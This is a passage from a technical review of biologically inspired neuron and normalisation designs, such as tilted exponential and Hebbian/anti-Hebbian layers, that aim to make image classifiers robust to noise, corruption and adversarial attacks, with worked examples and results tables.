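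The results for unfamiliar images are more consistent. AUROC rose on all six collections, and by about 10 points or more on four of them. But on Tiny ImageNet, both networks were close to guessing, and the difference between them was smaller than the reported uncertainty.

These gains may not come entirely from the metric, because the pooling and the training loss also changed. Spratling and Schütt replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small area of the image, with Boltzmann pooling, which uses a smooth approximation to the maximum. Their version also pools over several channels, which are the outputs of units with different patterns. This might compensate for each unit's narrow response by letting several units represent variants of one feature.

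The other change was to the training loss. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding higher confidence in the correct class. A margin loss only requires the correct class's score to exceed the others by a set amount. The CIM networks used a variant called high error margin (HEM) loss, which concentrates on the most confident mistakes. Spratling and Schütt (2025) tested HEM on several architectures and datasets in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* and found it more effective than cross-entropy on a wide range of tasks.

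The loss alone might therefore explain part of the improvement. The AUROC gain is the hardest to attribute, because the rejection test used the highest class probability as its confidence score, and the loss directly shapes those probabilities. Training a conventional network with HEM and Boltzmann pooling would largely settle the question.

Spratling and Schütt did not report any adversarial attacks. They planned a more thorough evaluation but had apparently not published one by December 2026. An obvious test would target the division by small weights. Suppose a unit has weights (0.1, 2, 3) and receives the matching input (0.2, 4, 6). Raising the first input by 0.2 changes the weighted sum by less than 0.1%, but it changes the ratios of input to weight from 2, 2, 2 to 4, 2, 2. An attacker might find it hard to make such a unit respond to the wrong pattern but easy to stop it from responding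 to the right one. A low mask on the first input would protect the unit, if training had produced one.

### Requiring two filters to agree

A smaller change to the standard unit is to keep weighted sums but require two of them to be high at once. Grüning and Barth took the smaller of two filter outputs, and Grüning and colleagues multiplied the two outputs. The table compares both rules with averaging, using filters with weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5).

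| Input | First sum | Second sum | Average | Smaller of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.1) | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (4, 4) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

When the input changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the average stays at 1, but the smaller sum drops to 0.5. The slight change in the second row barely affects the product, which matters because adversarial attacks usually make small changes.

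The last row shows that these units still respond to the strength of an input as well as its match. The input (4, 4) is brighter than (1, 1) but matches just as badly, yet it produces twice the response of a perfect faint match under one rule and twelve times under the other. Both designs reduce this problem with instance normalisation, which rescales each filter's output by its mean and spread over the whole image. However, a bright patch in an otherwise faint image can still produce a strong response.

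A unit's selectivity depends on the angle between its two filters, and training sets that angle. If the filters are identical, the smaller of their outputs is an ordinary weighted sum. Most of the product units that Grüning and colleagues examined had different filters, but in more than 15% the two filters were nearly the same. These near-identical pairs were more common in later layers, so the AND operation seems to have been most useful in earlier ones.

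Both designs are modeled on the end-stopped cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to corners and line ends but much less to long straight edges. A unit that detects a horizontal edge AND a vertical edge acts as a corner detector. Uniform areas and straight edges make up most of a typical photograph, while corners are rarer and carry more information, so a unit tuned to corners describes the image efficiently. By this argument, such units should improve classification in general, whether or not they improve robustness.

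Grüning and colleagues tested whether training produced such units by showing their networks bright and dark squares and comparing the responses to edges and corners. The product units favoured corners more than ordinary units did, though the degree varied widely. Units resembling textbook models of end-stopped cells were rare.

### How networks with AND units performed

Both teams started from existing networks with layers grouped into blocks and blocks grouped into stacks, and replaced only the first block of each stack. Grüning and Barth built Min-Nets from four ResNets and three DenseNets, another family of convolutional networks, and trained them on CIFAR-10. Each of the seven Min-Nets had a lower average test error and fewer parameters than the network it was built from.

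They tested robustness only on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make image files smaller. Min-Nets changed fewer predictions than the original networks at all four plotted quality levels. But even at a quality setting of 90 out of 100, which alters the image only slightly, about 8% of their predictions changed.

The product networks, called FP-nets, also beat most of their counterparts on CIFAR-10 with fewer parameters. Grüning and colleagues reported the lowest test error reached at any point in training there, which makes every network look somewhat better than it would in use. Grüning and Barth avoided this by reporting the error at the end of training.

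The gains on ImageNet were small and depended on size.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 23.61 |
| FP-net, smaller version | 24.3 | 23.80 |
| FP-net, larger version | 26.0 | 23.24 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3.5 | 28.71 |
| FP version of MobileNet-V2 | 3.5 | 28.53 |

The smaller FP-net did slightly worse than ResNet-50 and the larger one slightly better, so the advantage at equal size must be very small. Grüning and colleagues also took the ResNet-50 figure from a public code repository instead of training that network themselves, and differences in training can easily shift the error by a few tenths of a point.

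The adversarial test used the one-step fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10 and changed each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest possible step. This changed 40% to 50% of predictions. Fewer predictions changed for FP-nets than for the networks they were based on. But finding a product unit's best response can take many steps, so a one-step attack can't show whether an attack with more steps would succeed.

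Unlike the old blocks, the new ones also used instance normalisation, applied each filter to a single channel instead of to all of them, and, in the FP-nets, added a convolutional layer per block. Grüning and Barth argue that the AND operation must be responsible for the improvements, because products, minima and an earlier version based on logarithms all gave similar ones. But the minimum and product blocks also share the normalisation and the single-channel filters. Neither paper reports results for the same block with the two filters averaged, which would have isolated the effect of the AND.

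*The receptron is a nonlinear threshold logic gate* (2025) proves that a unit whose weights depend on its inputs can compute an AND without a separate operation. Each input x has a preferred range, and a function f equals 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. The weight is (1 − f) ÷ x. Multiplying the weight by the input leaves 1 − f, so an input in its range adds 0 to the sum and an input outside it adds 1. The sum is the number of inputs outside their ranges, and a threshold can keep the unit from firing unless that number is zero. The unit then responds only inside a closed box, much as a distance unit responds only inside a closed ball around its centre.

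### Borrowing more of the biological neuron

Some researchers have tried to model the neuron's branches as well as its output. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) describes an MNIST classifier with ten neurons, one for each digit. Each neuron is a small tree of branches that receive excitation and inhibition directly from the image. The study compared additive inhibition, which subtracts from a branch's excitation, with shunting inhibition, which acts more like division.

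After training, excitatory connections in both versions tended to sample pixels that are active in the neuron's own digit, while inhibitory connections tended to avoid them. Shunting made the classifier modestly more accurate and preserved more information about the class under pixel noise. Ordinary fully connected networks still did better than either version under noise, so greater realism alone was not enough to make the networks more robust.

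Mohedano and Bertalmio (2026) are more optimistic. They replaced the standard unit with a recent model of cortical cells, without adding parameters, and report that the networks learned faster, memorised less and were more robust. The contrast suggests that the benefit depends on which feature of the biological neuron a designer copies.

### Switching between selectivity and tolerance

A classifier needs tolerance as well as selectivity, because it should still recognise a cat that has moved slightly to the left. In standard convolutional networks, convolutional layers detect patterns, and max-pooling layers output the strongest response in a neighbourhood, wherever it occurs. Convolution is somewhat like an AND, and max-pooling is somewhat like an OR.

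A real neuron can switch between needing two inputs together and responding to either one. Suppose it fires when its total input reaches 1. If the two inputs are each worth 0.6, it fires only when both are active, but if they are each worth 1.2, either is enough. Earlier recordings from the auditory system of songbirds had shown neurons whose behaviour changed with input strength in this way. In *Biomimetic computations improve neural network robustness*, Evanson, Lavrov and colleagues (2023) built a "flexible layer" to test whether artificial networks could benefit from the same ability.

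The layer performs convolution and max pooling in parallel. Each unit outputs the pooled value if that value is below a threshold T, and the convolution result otherwise. The standard version therefore uses the tolerant operation for weak inputs and the selective one for strong inputs, which is the reverse of what the biological argument suggests. Evanson and colleagues also tested the biological order and a version with the same fixed threshold for every unit. The table gives results for a small network on Fashion-MNIST, under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by 0.1.

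| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 87.7 | 27.3 |
| Pools weak inputs, one fixed threshold | 86.3 | 44.4 |
| Pools weak inputs, standard version | 85.2 | 36.4 |
| Pools strong inputs (the biological order) | 84.6 | 31.9 |

All three flexible networks resisted the attack better than the ordinary one, but the version closest to biology helped least. Another version drew its thresholds at random each time it processed an image. In tests on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a larger convolutional network, this version did better against strong one-step attacks than the standard flexible layer or ordinary convolution. If random switching works that well, the benefit can't come mainly from matching the operation to the strength of the input.

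The experiment is also a poor test of selectivity, because the selective option is the ordinary weighted sum. No unit in the flexible layer detects patterns more sharply than a baseline unit, and some units pool instead of detecting patterns. Any gain is therefore better evidence for adding tolerance than for sharpening units.

With one flexible layer, VGG16's accuracy under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack rose from 24.8% to 33.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. When the attack used a different network to estimate the gradients, the two versions were almost equal, at 60.4% and 60.2%. The ordinary network's 24.8% is surprisingly high, which suggests that the first attack was weak and makes that comparison less reliable. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8/255, and Dai and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.01% with the same limit,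 although the networks differ.

The switch might also hinder an attacker's search. Evanson and colleagues used a steep but smooth curve to choose between the operations. When the pooled value is 0.2 away from the threshold, the curve is almost flat, so an attacker can learn very little from the gradient about how to flip the switch. This would produce gradient masking in the layer even if a harmful change were close by.

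The results on corrupted images suggest a more ordinary explanation for part of the robustness, which is a reliance on coarse shapes. A single flexible layer made little difference. Using flexible layers throughout VGG16 raised accuracy on noisy images by 7% at the highest severity but made the network the least accurate of the three on blur, weather and digital artefacts. Tests that filtered out different levels of detail showed that this network depended heavily on coarse structure. It was also better at recognising line drawings (by 14%), silhouettes (7%) and contours (6%) of familiar objects. A network that relies on coarse shapes should cope well with fine-grained noise, but it has less other information to use when corruption disturbs the shapes.

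### Letting the network choose how to combine its inputs

A designer can let training adjust how a neuron combines its inputs instead of choosing a rule in advance. In *Beyond Weighted Summation*, Bozyigit (2026) built neurons that blend the weighted sum with one or two alternatives and learn how much each contributes.

Both alternatives multiply each input by its weight as usual, then take an average in which some products count more than others. The F-Mean rule converts each product to a positive number, which is close to the product when the product is large and close to zero when it is very negative. It then raises this number to a learned power p to decide how much the product counts. The Gaussian support rule makes a product count more when it is close to the others, and a learned width σ sets how close it must be. The table applies both rules to three products, using values of p and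 σ that Bozyigit's networks learned.

| Products of inputs and weights | Ordinary average | F-Mean, p = 0.43 | Gaussian support, σ = 4.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| 1, 1, −10 | −2.7 | 0.9 | −1.4 |

Bozyigit found that p settled between 0.43 and 0.50 in every network and interpreted this as a preference for suppressing extreme values, but the first row of the table contradicts that interpretation. F-Mean counts all products equally when p is 0, and any higher value gives large products more influence than they have in an ordinary average. Although the learned values suppress extremes compared with p = 1, where training started, p = 1 is not equivalent to an ordinary neuron.

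The second row matters more for selectivity because F-Mean almost ignores large negative products, which are strong evidence that the input does not fit. In the blended neurons, the ordinary sum keeps between 21% and 31% of the weight and can still reflect that evidence, but F-Mean makes the neurons less selective in this respect.

Gaussian support, like CIM, checks whether values agree, but it compares the products of inputs and weights, while CIM compares their ratios. With weights of (1, 2, 3), the matching input (2, 4, 6) gives products of 2, 8 and 18, while the mismatched input (14, 4, 2) gives 14, 8 and 6, so the products agree better for the mismatch. When values disagree, CIM weakens the response, while Gaussian support only reduces the influence of outliers. Gaussian support therefore helps a unit tolerate bad inputs, but would not stop it from responding to the wrong pattern.

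Bozyigit tested the neurons on CIFAR-10, with and without one level of random noise, and measured robustness as noisy accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | 52.30 | 51.45 | 0.984 |
| Fully connected, F-Mean | 55.17 | 53.56 | 0.971 |
| Fully connected, Gaussian support | 54.30 | 53.30 | 0.982 |
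| Fully connected, both | 55.21 | 54.72 | 0.991 |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 87.33 | 77.73 | 0.890 |
| Convolutional, F-Mean | 87.61 | 78.41 | 0.895 |
| Convolutional, Gaussian support | 86.60 | 77.33 | 0.893 |
| Convolutional, both | 86.37 | 77.52 | 0.898 |

The ratio is misleading here because a network can improve it by doing worse on clean images. All three new convolutional networks have a higher ratio than the ordinary one, but two of them classify fewer noisy images correctly. The network with both rules has the best ratio of the four and the lowest clean accuracy. Bozyigit's abstract also compares a ratio of 0.991 with a baseline of 0.890, but the first figure comes from a fully connected network and the second from a convolutional one. Against a baseline of the same type, the ratios are 0.991 versus 0.984 for the fully connected network and 0.898 versus 0.890 for the convolutional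 one.

The fully connected networks gained 2 to 3 points on noisy images. Their clean accuracy rose by about as much, so the gain came mostly from better classification overall, and two of the three lost slightly more accuracy to noise than the ordinary network did. The new convolutional networks all came within 0.7 points of the ordinary one in noisy accuracy. With 10,000 test images, each of those accuracies has a standard error of about 0.4 points from chance alone, and Bozyigit does not report the spread between training runs. The convolutional networks also used the new neurons only near the output, so the noise passed through several layers of ordinary weighted sums before reaching them.

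## Do normalisation and thresholds keep small disturbances out?

A disturbance that gets through a network's first layers can affect every later layer, so some researchers have tried to stop it close to the input. They keep the weighted sum but change the step after it so that strong responses suppress weak ones and a threshold sets the weakest to zero.

### Why fewer active units might help

Suppose a unit in the second layer has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, and a disturbance aligned with the weights changes each input by 0.05. The unit's sum shifts by 0.5. If a threshold has set 80 of the inputs to zero, and the disturbance is too weak to push them over the threshold, the sum shifts by only 0.1. But zeroing inputs also removes signal, so the 20 still active must respond strongly enough to carry the information alone.

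Sparse weights give a firmer guarantee than sparse activity, because the worst-case shift is proportional to the total size of the weights. A weight vector of length 1 that is spread evenly over 100 pixels has a total of 10, while one spread over 4 pixels has a total of 2. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses this fact to prove limits on how much damage an attack can do to simple classifiers. In its experiments, sparse projections of the image also resisted attacks better than ordinary projections. A threshold on activity gives no such guarantee, because an attacker may be able to push an inactive unit over it.

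### Dividing by the activity at each location

Divisive normalisation has a long history in artificial networks. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes it as a competition between filters applied to the same place in an image. Most convolutional networks now use batch normalisation instead. During training, this rescales each filter's output using its average and spread over a batch of images. After training, it uses stored values for both. It does not make filters compete at each place in the image.

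Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, brought competition back into the first six blocks of VGG-16. Each block processes its input in three steps:

1. Each filter computes its weighted sum, divides it by the length of its weight vector and applies a ReLU. A filter therefore can't win just by having large weights.
2. The block divides the result y by σ × Mmax + (1 − σ) × M. M is the average response of all the filters at that location, and Mmax is the largest such average anywhere in the image.
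3. An adaptive threshold keeps each filter's strongest 20% of outputs in the image and sets the rest to zero.

The table shows three filters at two locations, with σ set to 0.1, as in the experiments. The average responses are 2 and 0.2, so Mmax is 2.

| Location | Responses | Divided by the location's own average | Divided using the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4, 1, 1 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 |
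| Weak | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.79, 0.53, 0.26 |

If the block divided only by each location's own average, the top response at the weak location would become 1.5, almost as high as the 2 at the strong one, even if it came from noise. Including Mmax makes the divisor 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, which limits the response to 0.79. The division still boosts the weak location relative to the strong one, whose top response falls from 13 times the weak one's to 2.5 times.

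The division also leaves the proportions at each location unchanged, because all the filters there share a divisor. The strong location's responses have the ratio 4 to 1 to 1 before and after. Models of the cortex usually sharpen these differences by raising responses to a power before dividing, but Cekic and colleagues do not. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) puts the exponent at roughly 2 to 4, and an exponent of 2 would turn a ratio of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1.

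The competition affects the result when the threshold compares one filter's outputs across the image. The second filter responds with 1 at the strong location and 0.2 at the weak one. After the division, these become 0.50 and 0.53, because the filter has a much stronger competitor at the strong location. A threshold between 0.50 and 0.53 would silence the filter where its original response was higher. This makes the unit hyperselective, because a change that excites a competitor can weaken or silence the unit even if it does not change the unit's weighted sum.

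Normalisation and the threshold both depend on the relative sizes of responses, which limits what they can reject. Doubling every response also doubles the divisor and leaves the output unchanged, so an image of faint noise alone would produce the same activity as an image of strong noise. The threshold also lets each filter's best matches through, however poor they are. The block can therefore suppress weak noise beside a strong pattern, but it cannot detect when nothing in an image matches its filters well.

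With the JumpReLU nonlinearity, a response that passes the threshold keeps its full value. If the threshold is 0.5, raising a response from 0.49 to 0.51 makes the output jump from 0 to 0.51. In the sparse coding network, by contrast, a neuron's output rises smoothly from zero once its response crosses the threshold.

### Training filters to win clearly

Cekic and colleagues also trained the filters to produce a few strong responses. Hebbian learning strengthens a neuron's connections to the inputs that excite it. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) explains that, without competition, this typically leads neurons to respond to the same dominant features.

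The Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) cost creates competition by ranking the filters at each location. Training tries to increase

(average of the top K responses) − λ × (average of the remaining responses),

where K is 10% of the filters and λ is 0.1. With responses of (4, 1, 1) and a K of 1, the value is 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.9. Because the block divides out the length of the weights, a filter can raise its response only by turning towards the patch it sees. The winners turn towards the patch and the others turn slightly away. Training adds this goal to the usual one of classifying images correctly, giving it the most weight in the first block and the least in the sixth.

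### What each part contributed

Neither the standard network nor the new one was trained on noisy or attacked images. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, a quarter of the commonly used limit of 8/255.

| VGG-16 variant (accuracy on CIFAR-10, %) | Clean | Noise | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.5 | 26.6 | 10.4 |
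| All three changes | 87.3 | 64.0 | 21.5 |
| Without the HaH cost | 89.7 | 50.4 | 8.8 |
| Batch instead of divisive normalisation | 90.4 | 46.7 | 12.3 |
| Without the threshold | 89.9 | 37.5 | 3.7 |

The new network is much more accurate than the standard one under noise, even though it is less accurate without it. It keeps 73% of its clean accuracy, against 29% for the standard network. Cekic and colleagues also measured how much noise changed the activity entering each block, relative to the size of that activity. The change was smaller in the new network, especially in the first six blocks, so the modified layers reduced the disturbance before it reached the rest of the network.

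The adversarial result is more modest. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the new network still misclassifies almost four images in five. Without the threshold, accuracy falls to 3.7%, well below the standard network's 10.4%, so divisive normalisation and HaH training together made the network easier to attack. Training without HaH also takes accuracy below the standard network's. Both the threshold and HaH training seem necessary, which fits the idea that a threshold helps only if the surviving responses are strong. But the ablation removes one part at a time, so it doesn't show what any part would do alone.

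In a longer workshop paper, *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks* (2022), Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow tested their network on 16 common corruptions. Average accuracy was 67.7% for the new network, 53.0% for the standard one and 63.1% for one with adversarial training. Compared with the standard network, accuracy rose by an average of 24 points for the four kinds of noise, by 53 for reduced contrast and by an average of 8 for the other eleven corruptions, although it fell slightly for three of those eleven (fog, brightness and elastic distortion). A block whose output doesn't depend on the overall strength of its input would be expected to produce roughly this improvement for contrast, so the improvement may have little to do with selectivity.

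They also varied the number of modified blocks. Each extra block made the network more robust and slightly less accurate on clean images, and they could not train a network with more than six.

### The tilted exponential layer

Puranik, Beirami and colleagues (2024) reached a similar design from communication theory in *Improving Robustness via Tilted Exponential Layer*. When the possible signals are known in advance, a radio receiver can use a template of each one as the weights in a weighted sum of the incoming signal. The highest sum indicates the most likely message. Engineers call this a matched filter, and it gives the best possible signal-to-noise ratio when the noise is Gaussian.

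Stronger responses are proportionally less affected by noise. If a filter's weight vector has length 1, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each input typically changes its response by about 0.1, whatever the individual weights are. That is 2.5% of a response of 4, but about 33% of a response of 0.3.

A network has no list of possible messages, so the tilted exponential (TEXP) layer has to learn its templates. Training tries to increase

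(1 ÷ t) × log(average of exp(t × a)),

where a is a filter's response, the average runs over all the filters at a location, and t is a number called the tilt. A low tilt makes this close to the plain average of the responses, and a high tilt makes it closer to the largest one. For responses of (4, 1, 1), the plain average is 2. The formula gives 2.2 at a tilt of 0.192 and 3.4 at a tilt of 1.92.

In use, the layer replaces the ReLU and batch normalisation with a softmax, which turns the responses into shares that add up to 1:

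share = exp(t × a) ÷ (sum of exp(t × a) over the filters).

The softmax is a form of divisive normalisation that uses exponentials where the cortical model uses powers. Under the theory's assumptions, each share is the probability that its filter's template produced the patch. The shares at the training tilt also determine how strongly each filter turns towards the patch during training.

The tilt corresponds to 1 divided by the variance of the noise, so setting it high assumes that the data are clean. Puranik and colleagues used a tilt of 1.92 in training, when the images were clean, and lowered it to 0.192 in use to allow for disturbances.

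| Responses | Shares at the training tilt | Shares at the tilt in use |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.994, 0.003, 0.003 | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |

At the strong location, the winning filter gets almost all of the training update. In use, the layer allows more for the chance that noise caused the difference between the filters. A threshold then removes any share that is less than half a standard deviation above that filter's average for the image. Using a threshold avoids sorting the outputs, which made HaH training slow. One pass through the training data took 27.5 seconds with TEXP, 107.3 with HaH and 18.9 with the standard network, all on the same graphics processor.

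### Does the softmax really reduce sensitivity?

With two filters, each share depends on the difference between their responses. If d is that difference multiplied by the tilt, the stronger filter's share, s, is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)). This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and its slope is s × (1 − s). When the filters tie, both shares are 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. When d is 4, the shares are 0.982 and 0.018, and the slope is about 0.018. A disturbance that changes d by 0.1 therefore moves the shares by about 0.025 in a tie but by less than 0.002 when d is 4. An active ReLU would pass on the full change in both cases.

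This argument works well when one response clearly wins, but it probably explains little of what happened on CIFAR-10. At a tilt of 0.192, a d of 4 requires a difference of about 21 between the two responses. The first layer's filters have 27 inputs, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, no response can exceed √27, or about 5.2, in magnitude. The tilt is 1 ÷ √27, so d can then be at most 2, where the slope is still 0.105.

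At such a low tilt, the softmax is nearly linear. With M filters, each share is roughly

(1 + t × (the filter's response − the average response)) ÷ M.

For (4, 1, 1), this gives 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, close to the exact shares. The softmax mainly subtracts the activity that the filters have in common. An ordinary weighted sum could do the same, so the softmax's iso-response surfaces are nearly flat. Most of the robustness is therefore more likely to come from the threshold and the learned filters than from the softmax.

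### Results with and without data augmentation

Puranik and colleagues replaced only the first layer of VGG-16 with a TEXP layer. They also combined this layer with data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images. AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment use general changes such as rotations and colour shifts, while adversarial training uses images altered by an attack. Each cell shows the figure for the ordinary network, then the figure for the network with the TEXP layer, averaged over five runs.

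| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Noise (%) | Average of 19 corruptions (%) | Adversarial changes up to 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 92.3 → 88.3 | 24.8 → 75.1 | 72.3 → 80.4 | 10.3 → 41.5 |
| AugMix | 93.0 → 88.8 | 62.9 → 78.9 | 83.6 → 83.5 | 13.6 → 42.5 |
| RandAugment | 93.3 → 89.9 | 43.3 → 74.3 | 80.7 → 82.9 | 14.3 → 40.0 |
| AutoAugment | 93.5 → 90.1 | 46.5 → 72.7 | 81.6 → 82.6 | 9.8 → 35.0 |
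| Adversarial training | 88.0 → 86.4 | 78.8 → 81.1 | 79.4 → 80.4 | 72.8 → 66.8 |

Without augmentation, one TEXP layer did better than six HaH blocks, which had 62.8% accuracy under noise and 20.0% under attack in the same tests. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, and better classification overall doesn't explain it, since clean accuracy fell by 4 points.

However, augmentation provides much of the same benefit. With AugMix, the TEXP layer no longer raised average accuracy on corrupted images. It added 4 points at the highest severity but lost an average of about 1 point at the four milder levels. A user who expects only mild corruption and can use AugMix has little reason to add the layer. The layer is more useful when the corruption may be severe or when its type is hard to predict. Even with AugMix, the layer raised accuracy on the worst corruption type, averaged over all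 severities, from 65% to 77%.

Adding a TEXP layer to adversarial training lowered accuracy by 6 points under the kind of attack used in training. But accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.5% under an attack that limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. The layer seems to broaden the network's protection while weakening it against the kind of attack it trained on.

Puranik, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning via Layerwise Tilted Exponentials*, tried an earlier version in which all 65,536 outputs of the layer competed, across locations as well as filters. Without augmentation, this wider competition was less effective, with 68.4% accuracy under noise and 27.6% under attack. Combined with adversarial training and a "balanced" objective that also turns poorly matching filters away from the patch, it averaged 84.1% on corrupted images. They warn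 that giving the objective too much weight early in training may harm performance, because the filters start out random and a poor match is not yet very informative.

The benefit was smaller on collections with more classes. The tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet used no added augmentation and reported no adversarial attacks.

| Network and data (accuracy, %) | Clean | Noise | Average over corruptions | Average at highest severity |
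|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.2 → 78.4 | 9.6 → 31.4 | 51.3 → 56.7 | 34.8 → 40.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.5 → 72.0 | 55.6 → 62.6 | 38.3 → 41.8 | 17.9 → 21.0 |

On ImageNet, the network gained about 3.5 points of accuracy on corrupted images and lost about the same amount on clean ones. Accuracy on the worst corruption at the highest severity stayed at 3.3%. Puranik and colleagues tuned the settings only lightly and expect more tuning and more TEXP layers to help.

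### The cost of suppressing weak evidence

A weak response may be noise or a faint part of the picture. At a tilt of 1.92, a filter that responds with 1 has a share of 0.77 when the two other filters respond with 0, but only 0.003 when they respond with 4 and 1. Puranik and colleagues acknowledge that a higher tilt reduces sensitivity but may discard too much information. The drop in clean accuracy suggests that both designs already discard some evidence that the classifier could have used. Removing any one of the three parts of the HaH design raised clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

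The problem is clearest with fog. At the highest severity, accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images fell from 63.8% to 51.8% with the TEXP layer, and from 76.5% to 62.2% with AugMix. Accuracy on low-contrast images rose from 19.9% to 66.0%, so faintness alone can't explain the drop. The difference may be that reduced contrast weakens the whole image evenly, which a relative threshold can compensate for, while fog varies from place to place.

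### Is the gain from competition or from the filters?

The TEXP ablation adds the parts one at a time, in single runs on CIFAR-10.

| First layer of VGG-16 (accuracy, %) | Clean | Noise | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3 | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| With the threshold | 91.6 | 39.1 | 16.1 |
| With softmax instead of batch normalisation as well | 90.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 |
| With the training objective as well | 88.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 |

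The training objective accounts for more than half of the adversarial gain and over a quarter of the gain under noise. It changes which patterns the filters learn, but not how a unit combines or suppresses responses. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so filters that match typical patches may become smoother, and smooth filters average out fine-grained noise without any competition. Training an ordinary first layer with the same objective would show how much of the benefit comes from the filters alone, but the ablation doesn't include that network.

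The softmax step is also ambiguous, because it both adds competition and removes batch normalisation. Noise shifts the average and spread of a layer's activity, so the values that batch normalisation stored during training no longer match the layer's activity. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues greatly improved accuracy on several datasets by re-estimating these values from as few as 32 corrupted images, without retraining the network. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), using values from the current batch raised average accuracy on severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images from about 33% to 54%, and from about 10% to 40% for Gaussian noise alone.

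Removing batch normalisation may help on its own. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compared matched networks with and without it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The normalised networks often stayed accurate under slight noise but failed more abruptly as the noise grew stronger, while the others usually declined more gradually.

Batch normalisation can't explain the whole effect, though. In the HaH ablation, the version that kept it reached 46.7% under noise, 20 points above the standard network. Only the further 17 points gained by replacing it with divisive normalisation are in doubt. The new layers are also more practical than re-estimation because they process each image separately and don't need a batch of corrupted images. A fair comparison would include the standard network with re-estimated values and a version with no normalisation in the modified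 layers, but neither team reports results for these.

### Other normalisation layers and recent work

Divisive normalisation has had mixed results elsewhere. *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* reports that adding a version with learned parameters always improved recognition when the network already used batch normalisation. In *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024) tested it in networks that divide an image into labelled regions and found the largest gains in dim and low-contrast scenes. The HaH network also showed a large gain on low-contrast images.

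*Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions* (Cirincione et al.) reports an 18% relative gain on corrupted images, with almost no change in clean accuracy, for a network with a front end modelled on V1. But in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), adding "tuned normalization" to a ResNet-50 changed its score only from 20.7% to 20.5% on noisy images and from 23.0% to 23.7% on blurred ones. Adding divisive normalisation to a network is evidently not enough to make it resist noise.

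Networks can also weaken noise without sparse activity. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) describes a normalisation layer that pushes each unit's activity towards a bell curve, rather than towards a few strong responses among many zeros. Noise added inside networks with this layer generally disturbed later layers less than it did in networks with ordinary batch normalisation.

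Puranik and colleagues seem not to have published a successor to the TEXP layer by December 2026, but others have published related work. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) regulate each unit with a fixed rule based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours. The rule uses the average input activity around a unit. It favours switching on an inactive unit when about five-eighths of the neighbourhood is active, and keeping an active unit on when about three-eighths is. They report much better accuracy under pixel noise, with some loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The rule can excite units as well as inhibit them, and it does not depend on how well an input fits a unit's weights, so the gains are evidence for local regulation in general rather than for selectivity.

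Similar experiments have begun on language models. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserted a component that rewrites a model's internal activity using a limited number of active features. Attack prompts designed for the original model worked less often on the modified one, and their success rate fell further as the number of active features decreased. The tests mostly used attacks transferred between the two versions, so they provide little evidence about attacks designed for the modified model.

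## Does inhibition copied from the visual system filter out corruption?

Another way to stop a disturbance early is to copy a circuit from the visual system and put it at the front of the network, before most of the learned layers. Researchers have copied push-pull inhibition, the influence of neighbouring cells, and the whole route from the retina to V1. Most of these front ends raise accuracy on noisy images. But many also smooth the image or change which details pass through, and ordinary weighted sums can do both, so it is hard to tell whether inhibition causes the improvement.

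### Subtracting the response to the opposite pattern

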